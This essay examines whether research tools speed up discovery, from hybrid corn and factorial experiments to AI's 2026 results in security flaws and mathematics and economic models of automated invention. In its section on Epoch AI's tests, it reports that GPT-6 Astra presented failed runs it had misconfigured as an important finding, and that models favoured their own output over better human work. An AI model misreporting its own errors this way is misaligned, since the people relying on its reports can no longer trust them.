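The four jumps may not be real either. According to an essay published by the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the economy has, on average, grown faster as it has become larger. More people can think of more ideas, so a growing population might explain much of the acceleration without any change in method. The historical data are too poor to settle this. One researcher who modeled the same history mathematically, commenting on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, called the data "so bad" that elaborate mathematics may add little to informal debate.

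### Hybrid corn

Corn has much better records. The economist Zvi Griliches called the breeding of hybrid corn "the invention of a method of inventing", a phrase that Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, use for any research tool that changes how people invent. The method works like this:

1. A breeder pollinates corn plants with their own pollen for several generations, until each line breeds true. These inbred lines are small and weak.
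2. The breeder crosses two unlike lines, and the offspring are far more vigorous than either parent.
3. Crossing two of these hybrids with each other, the "double cross" of 1918, produces enough seed to sell cheaply.
4. The breeder tries many combinations in local fields and keeps the best.

The last step takes most of the work. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, stressed that breeders had to repeat it for each locality, partly because a hybrid suits a particular length of growing season. Superior hybrids reached the Corn Belt in the early 1930s, but good ones did not appear in the South until the mid-1940s. Evenson and Kislev (2005) point out that the method alone did not give anyone a usable variety.

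Even so, the effect on yields is easy to see. According to Nielsen's *Historical Corn Grain Yields in the U.S.*, American corn yields averaged about 26 bushels an acre from 1866 to 1936, with no appreciable improvement, although farmers chose which seed to save. Yields then rose by about 0.8 bushels a year until the mid-1950s, and have risen by about 1.9 bushels a year since.

Griliches estimated that hybrids yielded 15 to 20 per cent more, which on a 26-bushel crop is 4 or 5 bushels. Yields rose by about 14 bushels between 1937 and 1955, or 0.8 bushels a year, so a single switch to better seed explains only about a third of the rise. A method of inventing should add more than that, because breeders can use it again to improve on last year's hybrid, and they did. But farmers also bought machinery, pesticides and nitrogen fertiliser, and Nielsen quotes the economic historian Richard Sutch,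 who found that seed companies put their profits from the first hybrids into more research. Some of the gain therefore came from extra effort, which the new method had made worth paying for.

Genetic engineering, a newer breeding tool, did not speed up the growth of corn yields, which stayed at 1.9 bushels a year. Seed companies began selling corn with inserted genes for resistance to insects and weedkillers in the mid-1990s, and some people in the industry promised average yields near 300 bushels by 2030. Nielsen attributes the unchanged trend to the fact that these genes protect the yield a plant could already reach but do not raise it.

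### Testing several things at once

Hybrid breeding is a general method only for crops, but statistical experiment design can also be used in fields such as chemistry. It grew out of work at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, where the statistician Ronald Fisher wanted to make field trials more precise and to know how large an error to expect. *The arrangement of field experiments* (Fisher, 1926) was his first attempt to set out the principles.

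Suppose a farmer wants to test nitrogen, lime and early sowing. Testing each treatment by itself on four plots, with four untreated plots for comparison, takes 16 plots. A factorial experiment needs eight, one for each combination of the three treatments, including none of them. Four of the eight have lime and four do not, and each group has the same mix of the other treatments, so comparing the groups shows the effect of lime. The farmer can use the same eight plots to measure the effects of nitrogen and early sowing. Each comparison is still four plots against four, so it is as precise as before on half the land. With seven treatments, a factorial experiment needs a quarter of the land for the same precision.

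The design also shows when the effect of one treatment depends on another, for instance if lime helps only where there is nitrogen. Our baker got stuck at 21 °C because she changed time and temperature separately. If she had varied both together, she would have seen that a warmer dough needs a shorter rise.

Industry took up these methods after the Second World War. Penn State's *A Quick History of the Design of Experiments (DOE)* identifies a 1951 paper by Box and Wilson as the key one. It treated the output of a process as a surface above its settings and looked for the highest point. The optimiser that developed the chocolate chip cookies does something very similar.

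Experimental design is probably the best example of a method that is both general and useful, yet it is hard to find evidence that it changed the pace of any field. One reason is that it reduces the number of plots a wheat trial needs, but the trial still takes a season, which limits how fast the research can go.

### Computers and drug screening

Cockburn and colleagues contrast narrow research tools with broad ones. The OncoMouse, a mouse engineered for medical research, changed biomedicine but is irrelevant to energy or aerospace. Optical lenses and digital computing opened up new questions in many fields. According to Hanson, however, computing has yet to change the economy's growth rate, and research became far less productive in at least one industry that used computing heavily.

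In the pharmaceutical industry, new drugs per research dollar fell a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, a trend that Scannell and his colleagues named Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). Research tools improved enormously over the same decades. Companies adopted automated screening, X-ray crystallography and computer-aided design, and the cost of reading DNA fell even faster than the cost of computing.

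Scannell thinks the most important cause is probably that old drugs are good and cheap. A generic often costs about a tenth as much as the branded drug it replaces, so a new drug for the same disease has to be much better to be worth developing. Companies have therefore moved to diseases that earlier researchers failed to treat, such as advanced Alzheimer's. They have also given up some productive methods for good reasons, since doctors in the 1950s and 1960s tried new compounds on patients so freely that it would horrify people today.

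His other main cause is that the laboratory models researchers use to predict what a drug will do in patients, such as diseased mice or cells in a dish, have become less reliable. Suppose a company tests 100 compounds in mice and takes the best one into human trials, and that results in mice have a correlation of 0.3 with results in people. If both follow bell curves, the chosen compound will on average be 0.75 standard deviations better for patients than a typical one. Screening 10,000 compounds instead raises the figure to 1.16. Screening only 100 compounds, but with a model that has a correlation of 0.5, raises it to 1.25, so in this example the better model helps more than screening a hundred times as many compounds.

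Good models also tend to fall out of use, because they lead to good drugs, which become cheap generics and end the demand for new ones. The diseases that still need drugs are the ones with bad models. A company that pays for a better model can't keep the benefit to itself, since its rivals learn from the first successful trial which mechanism works. The turn to rare diseases after 2010 fits this account too, because genetics gave researchers better models for some of them.

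### Sixty-six cost curves

Corn and drugs are only two cases, and they point in opposite directions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, took a broader view of progress before current AI in its August 2026 note *How much has discovery accelerated?*, using the costs of 66 technologies from a Santa Fe Institute database. Many of the cost curves are roughly straight on a logarithmic scale, which means that costs fell at a roughly constant percentage rate.

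Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assembled this set and found a statistically significant fall in cost for 53 of the 66 technologies. The cost fell by about 57 per cent a year for DNA sequencing, 39 per cent for transistors, 10 per cent for solar panels and 2 per cent for American milk. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) reports a similarly wide range for measures of performance, from 3.1 to 65 per cent a year, with each technology improving at a roughly constant rate.

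The data are too thin to conclude from this steadiness that general research tools did little to speed up progress. If computers or factorial experiments had made researchers much better at their jobs, some of the lines would probably have steepened, but many of the series have only 15 or 20 yearly points in which to see a change. About two thirds of the 66 are chemicals, and most of those series stop in 1972, so the typical one starts after Box and Wilson's paper and has no earlier data to compare with. Farmer and Lafond mention that longer records of computing power do steepen.

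Costs are also an imperfect measure of invention. Television sets got much better as well as cheaper, but the data include only the change in cost. American corn is among the 13 technologies whose costs did not fall significantly, even though breeders raised its yield. Some of the fall in costs may also come from factories gaining experience rather than from research. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites work by the economist William Nordhaus showing that statistics can't easily separate this learning from technical change that would have happened anyway.

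### Two histories, one curve

Longer and cleaner series would still leave a problem of interpretation. The pace of progress depends on at least three things:

yearly improvement = research effort × quality of method × ease of what is left to find

Suppose the energy a battery can store grows by 4 per cent a year for forty years, while the number of researchers rises from 100 to 400. Here are two invented histories that would produce exactly this record. In both, the quality of the method and the ease of the problems start at 1.

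| Year | Researchers | History A: quality × ease | History B: quality × ease | Yearly gain in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 × 1 | 1 × 1 | 4% |
| 20 | 200 | 1 × 1/2 | 2 × 1/4 | 4% |
| 40 | 400 | 1 × 1/4 | 4 × 1/16 | 4% |

In history A, battery researchers keep mixing chemicals by trial and error. They run out of simple mixtures, and by the end each improvement takes four times as much work as it did at the start. In history B, they adopt factorial experiments and later computer simulation, which together make each researcher four times as effective. But improving batteries gets harder much faster than in history A, and the better methods only partly make up for it.

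An economist could not tell history A from history B by looking at the curve. Knowing the number of researchers wouldn't help, because research productivity, the quantity that Bloom and colleagues measure, falls to a quarter of its starting level in both. Yet the tools' value differs greatly between the two. History A has no new methods to lose, but if researchers in history B lost theirs in year 40, progress would drop from 4 per cent a year to 1 per cent.

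So flat progress neither proves that general methods are useless nor supports them. People who favour a tool that didn't speed up discovery can say that the problems got harder, but that claim needs separate evidence. Scannell has some for drugs, since people can check the growth in cheap generics without looking at research productivity, but few fields have evidence that concrete.

### Telling the histories apart

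Timing helps a little in separating the effect of a new tool from the effect of easy improvements running out, because tools arrive at particular dates and easy improvements usually run out gradually. Suppose a tool had suddenly doubled what every chip researcher could do, with research effort growing as before. If chips get harder to improve at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimate, the growth of transistor density would jump from 35 to 70 per cent a year. Researchers would then use up the easier improvements sooner, so half of the extra growth would be gone after about six years and nine tenths after 25. Density would end up growing at its old rate, about ten years ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

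A straight line long after a tool arrives is therefore weak evidence against the tool. A better test is whether progress was faster for a few years soon after it arrived. Moore's law shows no such burst, so a sudden doubling is unlikely. A slow improvement in methods, as in history B, would not bend the line. A small improvement would be hidden by noise, because in Farmer and Lafond's data the cost of transistors typically strays from its trend by about half a year's normal progress every year.

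Comparing fields over the same period holds the general tools constant, so it helps show the effect of the subject. Solar panels and nuclear power both came into use in the late 1950s, and their engineers had the same statistics and, later, the same computers. By 2013 the price of a watt of solar capacity had fallen about 2,330-fold after inflation, while the cost of nuclear electricity had roughly doubled or tripled. The tools may have helped both fields, and part of the nuclear increase paid for safety, but a gap this large suggests that the subject matters far more than the general tools available to everyone.

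The reverse comparison, with one subject and two dates of adoption, is more informative about tools. Parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn with hybrid seed by 1936, while parts of Alabama did not reach that share until after 1948. If yields in each place started rising when hybrids arrived there, the seed is a better explanation than anything that changed nationwide. But Griliches found that seed companies went first to places where they expected the largest profits. Iowa was already better corn country, and its farmers might have pulled ahead anyway.

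The most direct way to compare an old research method with a new one is to give both the same problem, starting point and budget. This is fairly easy with software. METR's note includes a record of Stockfish, a free chess program, in which every new version plays 20,000 games against the same unchanged opponent on the same machine. The program gained about 50 rating points a year from 2013 to 2026, and faster computers can't have inflated that figure. To compare methods, someone would have to go back to the 2013 version and let two teams improve it, one with only the tools of that time. This would be hard to do fairly, because people who know chess programming would already know which later changes worked, and a language model trained on discussions of those changes would also have that knowledge.

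## Where AI systems have sped up discovery and where they have not

*How much has discovery accelerated?*, a study METR conducted in August 2026, found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software flaws, some acceleration in mathematics, and no clear change in the improvement of algorithms. METR had AI agents collect every dated series they could find in public records of discovery, and looked for sudden changes in pace. It marked January 2026 as the point where the effects of language models might start to show. It counted all advances, whether or not anyone credited AI, to find out whether each field as a whole had sped up.

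### Software flaws

The table gives METR's counts of newly reported security flaws for four software makers or projects. cURL and OpenSSL are free programs that move and encrypt data for much of the internet. The "pace" column compares the 2026 count, scaled to a full year, with the 2025 count.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 so far | Pace compared with 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
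| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

Vulnerabilities credited to AI account for much of the rise in vulnerabilities found at cURL and OpenSSL, but little of it at Firefox and Microsoft. People there may have used AI without saying so. METR also suggests that companies may have spent more on ordinary searches because they feared that attackers would use AI.

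The counts overstate the gain because many of the new flaws are minor. At cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. The security firm VulnCheck found that the number of reported flaws grew by 45 per cent from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers had exploited grew by 10 per cent. That gap may narrow, since attackers often take months or years to exploit a flaw.

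AI now finds software flaws faster than engineers can safely repair them, which limits how quickly the public benefits from faster discovery. *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* (Linford, 2026) reports that bank executives and the US National Security Agency told Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had caused recent outages.

### Mathematics and algorithms up to August

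METR had more trouble measuring progress in mathematics. The number of new papers on the main public preprint server in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. But AI makes papers easier to write, so the increase is a poor measure of how much mathematicians had discovered.

Lists of open problems drawn up in advance are a better guide. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100, and from 2019 to 2025 people solved just under two a year. In the first eight months of 2026, AI systems settled one of them and half of another. An AI system also helped refute the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when a calculation made of polynomials can be reversed and was on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of 18 problems. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration, and with so few cases a lucky year would look much the same.

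For algorithms, METR followed seven series:

- the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard
- the time needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard
- how far a program can compress a fixed gigabyte of Wikipedia
- the speed of Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems
- the best known solutions to a public library of such problems
- the playing strength of the chess program Stockfish
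- the matrix-multiplication exponent, where lower is better

AI systems had set records in the two training contests. One system cut the image record of 2.59 seconds by about 23 per cent, but people had already made improvements as large. Stockfish's developers had credited a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6 per cent faster. METR found this puzzling, because in January TTT-Discover had beaten the best known result on all five optimisation problems its makers tried.

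Some of the seven could hardly have shown faster progress by August. Gurobi's makers publish speeds once a year, and the latest figure was from 2025. Nobody had beaten the Wikipedia record since October 2023, and that contest limits programs to a single ordinary processor, which rules out large language models. So the finding rests mostly on four cases: the two training contests, Stockfish, and the library of planning problems. It is reasonable evidence that AI had not transformed those four, but not that algorithms in general are hard for AI to improve.

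### Why the fields might differ

METR offers four possible explanations. One is that people have spent heavily on using AI to find flaws. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised up to $100 million of free use of its models for finding and fixing them, and nobody has done anything similar for chess programs. Another is that language models may be better at some kinds of problem than others, either because their developers trained them more on those problems or because of the nature of the problems.

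METR's third possible explanation is secrecy. An AI company that finds a faster way to train its models has good reason to keep it to itself, and OpenAI has mentioned internal gains, such as making its models more than 15 per cent more efficient at producing text. The last possible explanation is that some fields keep better records than others, and poor records hide any acceleration.

The lack of an automatic check can't explain the pattern, because timing a faster algorithm is as easy as confirming a security flaw with a working attack. Every series METR used has a fairly easy check, since fields without one seldom produce a number to plot. The comparison therefore can't show how AI affects the rest of science.

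Part of the difference may come from how each field measures progress. Suppose AI lets people make ten times as many attempts. In a search for flaws, the number found rises about tenfold if flaws are plentiful and each attempt has the same chance of finding one. In a search for a better algorithm, only the best attempt matters. If the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 is on average only about 30 per cent further above the typical attempt than the best of 100.

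### OpenAI's October release

Mathematics sped up much more after METR's comparison. In *The Month AI Conquered Math*, the newsletter writer Alberto recalls that in January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt put AI at about the level of contest problems. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, in most cases with a single prompt, which included the instruction that even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it". The manuscripts fell into 372 groups, each with a solution to a problem or progress on one, and the solutions took an average of about three hours of computing each. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model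 solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of the problems.

By one ranking, these results included 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) reports that about 300 of the results were formally verified, meaning that their proofs were written in a language such as Lean so that a computer could check every step. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, all from a group without Lean proofs. Three is a small number for so many papers, but the withdrawals suggest that errors are most likely to survive in proofs that have not been formally verified.

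One of the results changes METR's own table. The matrix-multiplication exponent fell from 2.3755 in 1990 to 2.371177 in August 2026, and humans proved every improvement up to 2024. The October release lowered it to 2.25, a reduction about 28 times as large as that of the previous 36 years. Doubling the size of two large matrices multiplies the work of multiplying them by about 5.17 with an exponent of 2.371, and by about 4.76 with an exponent of 2.25.

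The lower exponent is a bigger change to the theory than to computing. The exponent describes how the number of operations grows as matrices grow without limit, and a method with a lower exponent can have so much overhead that it is slower at any size people use. Mowshowitz quotes a reader who had not yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice. Unlike METR's other six series, improving the exponent requires a proof rather than a better program. So the one series that has clearly moved since August belongs with mathematics, and it is weak evidence that AI has begun to speed up practical algorithms.

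### The Riemann hypothesis and other famous problems

The October results also included a large step towards proving the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the zeros that matter of a certain function all lie on one line. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Earlier mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a region that got narrower with height, whereas the new proof excluded them from a strip of fixed width.

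The full proof came on 20 November from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that others confirmed fairly quickly that Lean accepted it. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that the first version was 17.4 million lines of Lean, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. That is still about 1,500 pages at 50 lines per page.

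In August, METR listed six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million reward, as open. By the end of November, AI systems had settled at least three of the six. The other two were the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and the Yang–Mills problem, about the theory behind the forces in atomic nuclei.

Famous cases are a poor measure of a field because people single them out for their fame. A better measure is the October release, which contributed 90 results from the list of 500. That is 18 per cent of the list in a single day, whereas people had been solving a little under 2 per cent of Green's list a year.

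The gap between the two lists is wide enough to be strong evidence that AI has sped up discovery in mathematics, even though the lists differ in subject and difficulty and whoever ranked the 500 may have known about the October results. Mowshowitz also quotes a commentator who asked two AI models to rank the discoveries of the past three years. In one model's top 100, 87 came from AI, including 59 from the October release. This is weaker evidence, because AI models may overrate the work of other AI systems.

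### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

None of these results shows how often a given model succeeds for a given amount of money. Terence Tao has complained that companies announce successes but not failures, and that they often leave out the cost and how much help mathematicians gave. *FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark that Tom Adamczewski of the research group Epoch AI and the mathematician Thomas Bloom designed to avoid these problems.

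Bloom runs a website that collects the problems Erdős posed. From 652 that were still open in August 2026, he picked the 68 conjectures that looked hardest and most interesting, and that would each merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. A model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300, a limit of 72 hours and a copy of 476,000 older mathematics papers, but no internet access. It succeeds only if it proves or disproves the conjecture in Lean.

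OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3 per cent). Four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then let GPT-6 Astra try many of the problems again, often with larger budgets, and it solved five in all.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
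| 74 | colouring networks | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | prime factors of sums | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | trees inside networks | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | how many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and asks how small the largest number can be in a set of n whole numbers if no two different subsets have the same sum. For four numbers, 1, 2, 4 and 8 works, but so does 3, 5, 6 and 7, which has a smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that the largest number can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that it can fall below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, however small, if n is large enough.

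The model solved two problems on every attempt and three others on some attempts. It failed all 172 complete attempts at 56 of the remaining problems. The original run cost roughly $10,000 for each problem solved. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, so the extra spending bought three more solutions at about $67,000 each, although part of it went to rerunning problems the model had already solved.

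The 3 per cent score and the 9 per cent in OpenAI's October release measure different things. OpenAI used a different model, which it kept for its own use, and counted partial progress. Bloom deliberately chose hard problems, whereas OpenAI's 4,000 presumably varied much more in difficulty. The Lean requirement may also lower the benchmark score, because a model can find a correct argument and then run out of money while writing standard background results in Lean. The 3 per cent is therefore a fair estimate of what a user could buy for $300 a problem in late summer, on some of the hardest questions available, but it is a poor guide to what the best system could do in December.

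### Work that no program can mark

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own work, where no program can check whether the result is good. In the October round, staff gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). People marked the results against the criteria they would apply to an employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average.

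In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out that meeting 65 per cent of the criteria does not mean the models do two thirds of the job. The criteria they met may be the easy ones, and an editor would still have rejected or revised every piece of work. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the output limit too low for some runs to finish, so 22 per cent of them gave no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models.

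Epoch repeated the test in November with six newer models, and none met the standard for an employee on any task (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. On one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models did as well as Epoch would expect from a contractor. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stay with their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

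The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which may be their most serious weakness. A system like AlphaEvolve improves because a program identifies the better candidates. If a model has to judge the candidates itself and favours its own work, running it for longer will not help, because it will keep the wrong ones.

This test is small, and all its tasks come from one organisation whose staff may grade work by their own taste. It also tends to understate progress. Epoch removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and the staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch removes tasks as soon as models pass them, models will always fail the ones that remain. The best score rose from 65 to 82 per cent in about a month, which suggests that models may soon pass the remaining tasks too.

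The contrast between mathematics and Epoch's work fits the idea that AI does best where answers are plainly right or wrong. Defector's *What Gets Left Out Of Math's New Era?* makes this argument about whole occupations. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds that benchmarks distort the evidence, because researchers build them from tasks that a program can mark, which are tidier than most real work. Results also vary within OpenAI, whose *Research acceleration* reports that its agents had a success rate of 79 per cent at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves its models.

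Clear right and wrong answers cannot fully explain where AI has sped up discovery. Physics has them too, but it often takes an experiment to tell them apart. Defector mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, without arriving at a realistic quantum theory of gravity. One failure on one of the hardest problems in physics proves little, but a program could not have checked the attempt the way it can check a Lean proof.

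### What a one-line prompt shows

Many of these discoveries began with a prompt that anybody could have written, and METR collected several examples. Anthropic used a one-paragraph prompt to ask its model Mythos Preview to find a security vulnerability in a program. Engineers with no security training left it running overnight and had working attacks by morning. In earlier work on the Riemann hypothesis, an Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematical choices to the model. The company Hiverge, which set the image-training record, concluded that breakthroughs no longer require expertise in the field.

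METR warns that an AI system that needs only a generic prompt may still depend on expertise used in choosing the problems, training the model and verifying the results. Such a system can therefore look like a more general method of discovery than it is.

Choosing the problems takes a great deal of expertise. The 4,000 questions that OpenAI used were open problems, so mathematicians had already turned vague puzzles into exact statements and decided that they mattered. Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says of his own research that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them". A lemma is an intermediate result on the way to a larger one. Asking a model to resolve a conjecture doesn't test whether it could have come up with the conjecture.

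Checking also depends on people, even when a computer does it. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians had in mind. For example, the word "density" in one Erdős problem had several possible meanings. An AI system disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, while a third version remains open. Bloom reviewed the statements a program had written for his benchmark to make sure they matched the original problems.

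This hidden help limits what we can conclude from the prompts, but it doesn't explain away the results, because one prompt used for thousands of problems can't contain the ideas needed to solve each one. The model had to find those ideas in several branches of mathematics, in theoretical computer science and in quantum physics, and nobody rebuilt it for each field. This is a change from 2025, when Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert was using it.

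Experts were still involved in the largest results. OpenAI's October step towards the Riemann hypothesis was one of the few results that took more than a single prompt, and Alpöge, who proved the full hypothesis with Claude, is a mathematician. Plausibly, generic prompts are enough for many problems, while the hardest still benefit from expert guidance. Nobody knows how much the guidance contributed, because neither company ran its hardest problems both with and without an expert.

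Training is harder to judge. If a general method may include one round of training that serves every field, as the case for learning at scale assumes, then expertise in the training data does not make the method less general. But if a company builds thousands of practice problems for mathematics, thousands more for programming and others for security, each with its own checking program, then people have rebuilt part of the method by hand for each field, and the prompt looks general only because that work came earlier. AI companies publish too little about their training to show which description is closer to the truth. A useful test would be to give a model generic prompts in a field where answers can be checked automatically but for which its developers never trained it. Success there would be much stronger evidence of a general method than proving another theorem.

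### Answers without understanding

Many mathematicians did not see the October release as progress. Matt Zaremsky had spent four years on the Boone–Higman conjecture, and his group made about one breakthrough a year. He compared the work to slowly uncovering a dinosaur skeleton, and the release to a company blowing up the site, handing over the bones and driving off. According to Daily Maverick, Tao remarked that one can't unhear a spoiler and was horrified at the loss of years of patient work by students and young researchers.

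Part of this is grief about careers, which has no bearing on whether discovery has sped up, but part is an argument about what a discovery is. A proof certifies that a statement is true and also explains why, in a way that readers can use on other problems. A Lean file of 76,000 lines certifies the statement perfectly but explains very little. In the Yang–Mills case, certification and explanation were completely separate. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists chosen by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version, while the company kept the 1,147-page written proof unreleased. In August the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have solved about 99 per cent of current questions, and that people would understand rather few of the solutions.

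The lack of understanding could slow later discovery. Mathematicians have usually found new conjectures while struggling with old ones, because they learn which techniques are promising and what else might be true. Defector argues that if AI resolves the old conjectures quickly, mathematicians may find fewer good new ones. This argument assumes that AI will not learn to pose good questions itself. Nobody has yet shown that it does this better than people, but nobody had shown that it could prove famous theorems until the past year.

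People can also work out the explanation afterwards. While trying to understand the disproof of Erdős's problem 1, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and found this version more natural. Repeated runs can also help by giving readers several ways to see why a conjecture fails. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments. Both examples are small, and Bloom describes the written accounts as placeholders until experts can prepare proper papers.

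There may be fewer mathematicians to do that work. Alberto's *New Survey* reports that when MIT surveyed 268 early-career mathematicians in October, about 70 per cent thought their chances of staying in the field had fallen since mid-July, and 9 per cent thought they had risen. The most worried may have been the most likely to answer, and many who doubt their future in the field will stay anyway. But graduate students and postdocs do much of the slow reading and rewriting that turns a new proof into something other people can use, and OpenAI's October release alone added 372 groups of results to read.

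## How much faster science would go if most of its tasks were automated

People still do most of the reading and explaining of new proofs, and tasks like that limit how much a faster machine can speed up research. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, and AI does 90 weeks of the work instantly. The project now takes ten weeks, so it is ten times as fast. A better AI can't speed it up further unless it takes over some of the remaining work. If the AI instead did the 90 weeks of work ten times as fast, the project would take 9 + 10 = 19 weeks, making it only about five times as fast.

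The last ten weeks consist of bottleneck tasks, which research cannot skip and which stay slow when other tasks speed up. Their effect on a field depends on whether they take up a researcher's working time. If a researcher has to spend ten weeks at the bench on each project, she can finish ten projects in the time one used to take. If she only has to wait ten weeks for seedlings to grow, she can start dozens of projects at once, and her output can rise far more than tenfold. But no project will finish in under ten weeks, and a project that builds on another's result has to wait for it.

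### A step every 23 years

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones extended this reasoning to the growth of a whole economy. They treated invention as a very large number of tasks, all necessary, and asked what happens as machines take over more of them each year. Clancy works through a simplified version with round numbers in *What if we could automate invention?*

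In Clancy's version, technology advances in steps, and each step takes twice as many years of researchers' work as the one before, to reflect Bloom and colleagues' finding that research gets harder. The number of researchers grows by 0.7 per cent a year and so doubles in about a century, which means that without automation, technology advances about one step per century.

Suppose that machines take over 2.3 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and the people who did those tasks move to the ones that are left.

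1. At the start, 1,000 researchers share 1,000 tasks, so each task has one researcher.
2. A year later, 1,007 researchers share 977 tasks, so each task has 1.03.
3. At 3 per cent a year, the number of researchers per task doubles in about 23 years. The next step needs twice as much work on every task, so society climbs one step every 23 years.
4. After a century, machines do 90 per cent of the tasks. Each task they can't do has about 20 researchers, and technology has climbed more than four steps instead of one.

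Progress is more than four times as fast as it would be without automation, but it never accelerates. Clancy compares research to a class project where nobody may leave until everyone has finished. Machines finish their part sooner every year, but the project can't end until people finish theirs. The pace therefore depends on how quickly machines take over new tasks, and is the same whether they already do 1 per cent of the work or 99 per cent. Clancy thinks this fits the computer age, when word processors, statistical software and search engines took over one research task after another while economic growth stayed steady or slowed.

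Once machines take over the last task, each step of progress could come faster than the one before. Clancy supposes that each step lets the economy build ten times as many robot researchers, while the next step is only twice as hard, so each step takes a fifth as long as the previous one. If one step took a century, the next would take 20 years, then four years, then less than one. After a few more, all the remaining steps would fit into three months, although Clancy points out that the speed of light would prevent this.

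The steady pace and the tenfold speed-up in the 100-week project can both be right, because the speed-up is temporary. Suppose AI took over 90 per cent of research tasks overnight and automation then stopped. On Clancy's assumptions, the next step would take about 14 years instead of 100. Each step is twice as hard as the last, so the following ones would take 24, 39 and 56 years, and the pace would gradually fall back towards one step per century.

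Clancy chose the 2.3 per cent to illustrate the argument, so the 23 years is not a forecast. If AI took over 20 per cent of the remaining tasks every year, a step would take about three years. The model therefore allows very fast progress, but not progress that keeps accelerating while machines take over tasks at a constant rate and some tasks still need people.

### Doing less of the slow task

Clancy says the most critical assumption is probably that more of one task cannot make up for less of another. In his example of where this fails, machines can analyse data but only people can run experiments. If a field could make the same discoveries with far fewer experiments and far more analysis, progress would accelerate as if machines could do everything. Clancy thinks the tasks only people can do are a bottleneck in a large share of innovation.

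Economists measure how well tasks can replace one another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, they can't replace one another at all, as extra engines are no use to a car maker who has run out of wheels. When σ is 1 or more, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of any other. Suppose a share s of the cost of research becomes free, and the people who did that work move to the remaining tasks and are just as good at them. The standard formula then gives

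speed-up = (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

| σ | 90% of research becomes free | 99% becomes free |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.3 | 27 times | 720 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The top row uses the simple arithmetic of the 100-week project. In the other rows, even a little substitution makes a large difference, provided that the automated work is free and unlimited. Most estimates of σ come from whole industries and economies, so they are a poor guide to which row describes a given laboratory.

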